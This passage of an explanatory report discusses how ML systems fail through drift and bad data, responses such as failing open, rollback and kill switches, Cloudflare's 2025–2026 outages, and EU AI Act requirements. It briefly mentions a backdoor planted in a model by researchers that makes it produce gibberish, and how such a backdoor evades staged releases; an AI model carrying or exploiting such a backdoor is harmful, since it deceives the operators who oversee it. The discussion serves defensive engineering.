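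After detecting a fault, engineers also have to find its cause and fix it. In Cloudflare's timeline, an automated test detected the November fault 3 minutes after the first customer errors. Engineers took about 2 more hours to focus on restoring the feature file, and another 53 minutes to restore it. A check on the file would have saved most of those 2 hours, because it would have identified the file as the cause.

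Without such a check, a developer may be unable to tell which of several causes produced the symptom. Chen and colleagues mention faulty graphics processors that made a model produce gibberish, and the backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues has the same effect. A developer who suspected poisoning could spend weeks searching the training data when the fault was in the hardware.

### Sound data that no longer fit

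Drift is a harder problem for data controls because the data are genuine. It takes two main forms. In one, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, as when customers start buying furniture and flights by card. In the other, the inputs look much the same but their meaning changes, so the probability of an answer given an input, P(*y*|*x*), is different.

A change in what the data means can make a model fail without setting off an alarm. Suppose that out of a million purchases, 1,000 are fraudulent and 900 of those are above €400, so the toy fraud model catches 90 per cent of the fraud. If the thieves then learn to keep their purchases small, and only 100 of the 1,000 are above €400, the model catches just 10 per cent.

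If 3 per cent of all purchases used to exceed €400, 2.92 per cent do now. The population stability index for this change is about 0.00002, thousands of times below the level at which a bank would act. Every purchase has a known source, a valid signature and a plausible amount.

The check does flag the furniture and flights, but rejecting these purchases as faulty would be a mistake, because the bank would lose the examples from which a new model could learn that they are normal. The check only detects that the old and new data differ, so a person still has to decide which is out of date.

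Rootly, which sells incident management software, recalls on its blog that during the pandemic, machine learning teams' models received data unlike any they had seen before, even though the teams' code had not changed and their dashboards showed no problems. This is a vendor's anecdote, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates the mechanism well.

The usual fix is to retrain the model. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) described creating new models from fresh data. Their safeguards were to keep staff on call and revert to earlier models. In a follow-up study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), the researchers wrote that they had expected this stage to be fairly easy to automate but found that it took a great deal of manual work.

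Retraining also conflicts with the other controls. If the bank waits 60 days before training on new purchases, cardholders have time to report fraud and staff have time to discover false disputes like those at the petrol stations. But the model's training data is then always at least 60 days old. A shorter wait keeps the model more current but lets in more unverified labels. No waiting period removes both risks, and the right one depends on whether poisoned or outdated data is the greater threat to the bank.

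### When the check causes the outage

In November 2025, Cloudflare's software correctly detected that the feature file was too large. The outage came from its response, which was to stop.

A check that stops a service whenever it rejects data can do more damage than the data it guards against. Producing a new feature file every five minutes means 105,120 files a year. If the check wrongly rejects 1 in 10,000, it will raise about ten false alarms a year. If each one stops the service for 20 minutes, the service will be down for more than three hours in total, about as long as the November outage. If the service keeps using the previous file instead, it runs on slightly older data for five minutes after each false alarm.

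A rule that halts all of the bank's payments when a supplier's data look wrong also gives attackers an easy target. An attacker who wants to take the bank's fraud model offline by poisoning it has to corrupt much of its training data and wait for the next training run, but can trigger the halt by making one delivery look wrong.

### Five responses to a failed check

An operator can choose among several responses, and each has its own way of going wrong.

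| Response | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The program refuses the request, record or batch | Legitimate users lose service, and work piles up |
| Use a default | A fixed value replaces the missing answer | Other programs treat the default as a real answer |
| Return to the last known good version | The service keeps its previous data or model | The old version may be stale or already poisoned |
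| Release in stages | A few users receive the change first | Slow or rare faults pass every stage |
| Switch the feature off | The service runs without the model | Protection is lost, and the switch itself may fail |

#### Rejecting

Rejecting one malformed purchase inconveniences one customer, which is usually acceptable, but rejecting a whole batch delays everything behind it. If a pipeline has 25 per cent more capacity than it normally needs and a failed check halts it for 6 hours, it takes another 24 hours to catch up. McGlohon advises operators to provide capacity for such recoveries and to decide in advance which work goes first.

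#### Using a default

A default can also cause harm, as the old proxy's bot score of zero did in November. In a plan published that December, Cloudflare wrote that the software should have had validated defaults and that, if the bot model still failed, traffic should have passed with an acceptable classification.

Letting everything through is called failing open, and blocking everything is called failing closed. The bank handles about 4,000 purchases an hour, of which 1 in 1,000 is fraudulent, so failing open for an hour lets through about 4 fraudulent purchases, while failing closed leaves about 4,000 customers unable to pay. Failing open seems better unless thieves learn how to trigger the failure, which would soon lead to many more fraudulent purchases. As a compromise, the bank could approve purchases under €100 and ask customers to confirm larger ones by phone until the model is back.

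#### Returning to the last known good version

Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that it now uses the last known good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". If there is none, a service fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced functionality is better than no service. If the bot-detection system again received a file it could not read, it would keep the old one.

Falling back to the previous file works well when the file changes every five minutes, because the previous version is nearly as good. An old version becomes less useful as conditions change, so the operator should set a maximum age and raise an alarm before the file reaches it. Otherwise, an attacker who can make every new file fail could keep the bot detector on a version that the newest bots can evade.

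"Known good" means only that a version passed the checks used at the time, so even the bank's oldest snapshot may contain false labels.

A rollback has to restore a model together with the parts of the system that must match it. Suppose the bank moves its whole system to cents and trains a new model to match. If the new model performs poorly and staff restore only the old one, the original fault returns, because the old model was built for euros and now receives cents. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved 15.2 per cent of severe incidents by rolling something back, twice as many as they resolved by fixing code.

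#### Releasing in stages

If a new model reaches only 1 per cent of customers for the first ten minutes, a total failure costs as much service as six seconds of failure for everyone. A small fault is harder to see. Suppose the new model raises the share of declined purchases from 2 to 3 per cent. After *n* purchases, chance alone moves the measured share by about

√(0.02 × 0.98 / *n*).

The increase is four times this size only when *n* reaches about 3,100. At 1 per cent of 100,000 purchases a day, that takes three days. A backdoor would pass every stage unless somebody happened to use the trigger.

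A Cloudflare outage in February 2026 illustrates both the value and the limits of gradual change. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers were automating a risky manual task as part of the improvements Cloudflare had promised after November. A new program requested the customer address ranges due for deletion but left the relevant field empty. The receiving program treated the empty field as a request for all address ranges, and the deletions began.

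The fault was a mismatch of meaning like those that affect machine learning models, although no model was involved. Because the program worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges when an engineer stopped it, 50 minutes after the damage began. Nothing stopped it automatically, and Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, a program that halts changes when they happen too fast or too widely.

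Restoring the ranges then took more than four hours because the affected customers had lost different parts of their settings and engineers had no snapshot they could quickly put back. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes.

#### Switching the feature off

After the November outage, Cloudflare listed four remedies: treating its own configuration files as cautiously as files from users, adding more global kill switches, stopping error reports from using up system resources, and reviewing how each module of the proxy fails. A kill switch lets engineers turn off a feature everywhere at once.

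Less than three weeks later, a kill switch caused an outage. On 5 December, Cloudflare (2025) was changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Engineers used an existing kill switch to disable the rule that ran the tool, and this took effect across the whole network within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. The software skipped the rule as intended, but failed when it tried to read the result the rule would have produced.

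Websites that accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The bug had been in the old proxy for years. The new proxy did not have it, although only the old proxy had stayed up in November.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports killswitches, because every system eventually behaves in unexpected ways and engineers then need to be able to change it quickly. That is a fair reason to have the switch, but the bank should also regularly turn its fraud model off, in a test system or for a small share of purchases, to find out whether payments still work without it.

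Staff also need to be able to reach the switch. In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems blocked some employees from the tools they needed. By May 2026 the company had created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees had taken part in a drill.

Cloudflare considers the whole programme complete and believes it would have prevented both outages. That belief is plausible because the measures address the causes the company identified, but only future faults can test it.

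### From 190 minutes to ten

A year has 525,600 minutes. If the November outage lasted from 11:20 to 14:30, or 190 minutes, and nothing else went wrong that year, Cloudflare's availability was

1 − 190/525,600 ≈ 99.964 per cent.

If the machines had rejected the bad file and returned to the old one within ten minutes, availability would have been about 99.998 per cent. Downtime would have been one nineteenth as long, although the two percentages are almost the same.

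Measured availability depends on what counts as downtime. In its December plan, Cloudflare put the November outage at about 2 hours and 10 minutes, which gives an availability of 99.975 per cent. Counting until all services had recovered at 17:06 gives 99.934 per cent. The December outage adds 25 minutes if any failure counts, or 7 minutes if each minute is weighted by the share of traffic affected. A company that makes an availability promise should therefore state how it measures downtime.

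These figures leave out the customers on the old proxy, who had service throughout November's outage but received wrong bot scores. A fallback that lets traffic through unscored would also raise availability without correcting any scores. The bank should separately report how long its fraud model ran on a fallback, because otherwise a service that fails open every night could appear nearly perfect.

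### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets separate requirements for data quality and resilience to faults. Both apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants.

Article 10, on data governance, requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, record where it came from, and examine it for gaps and possible bias. The data used for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Ensuring that data is representative takes more than checking its format and origin, since an authentic data set can still leave out half of a bank's customers. But the article concerns the data used to build and test a model, so it would not by itself require a bank to check live purchases for amounts in cents.

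Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. According to the non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, with measures against attacks that include data poisoning. The article allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but leaves them to choose between failing open and failing closed.

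For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased output becomes input for later training. That would apply to a lender that recorded every rejected applicant as a bad risk. The article's list of attacks does not include sponge examples, but its general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's performance seems to cover them.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters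 Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, since other parts of the Act remain in force.

The bank's credit-scoring model will therefore have to comply from December 2027. Its fraud model probably won't have to, because Annex III's creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.
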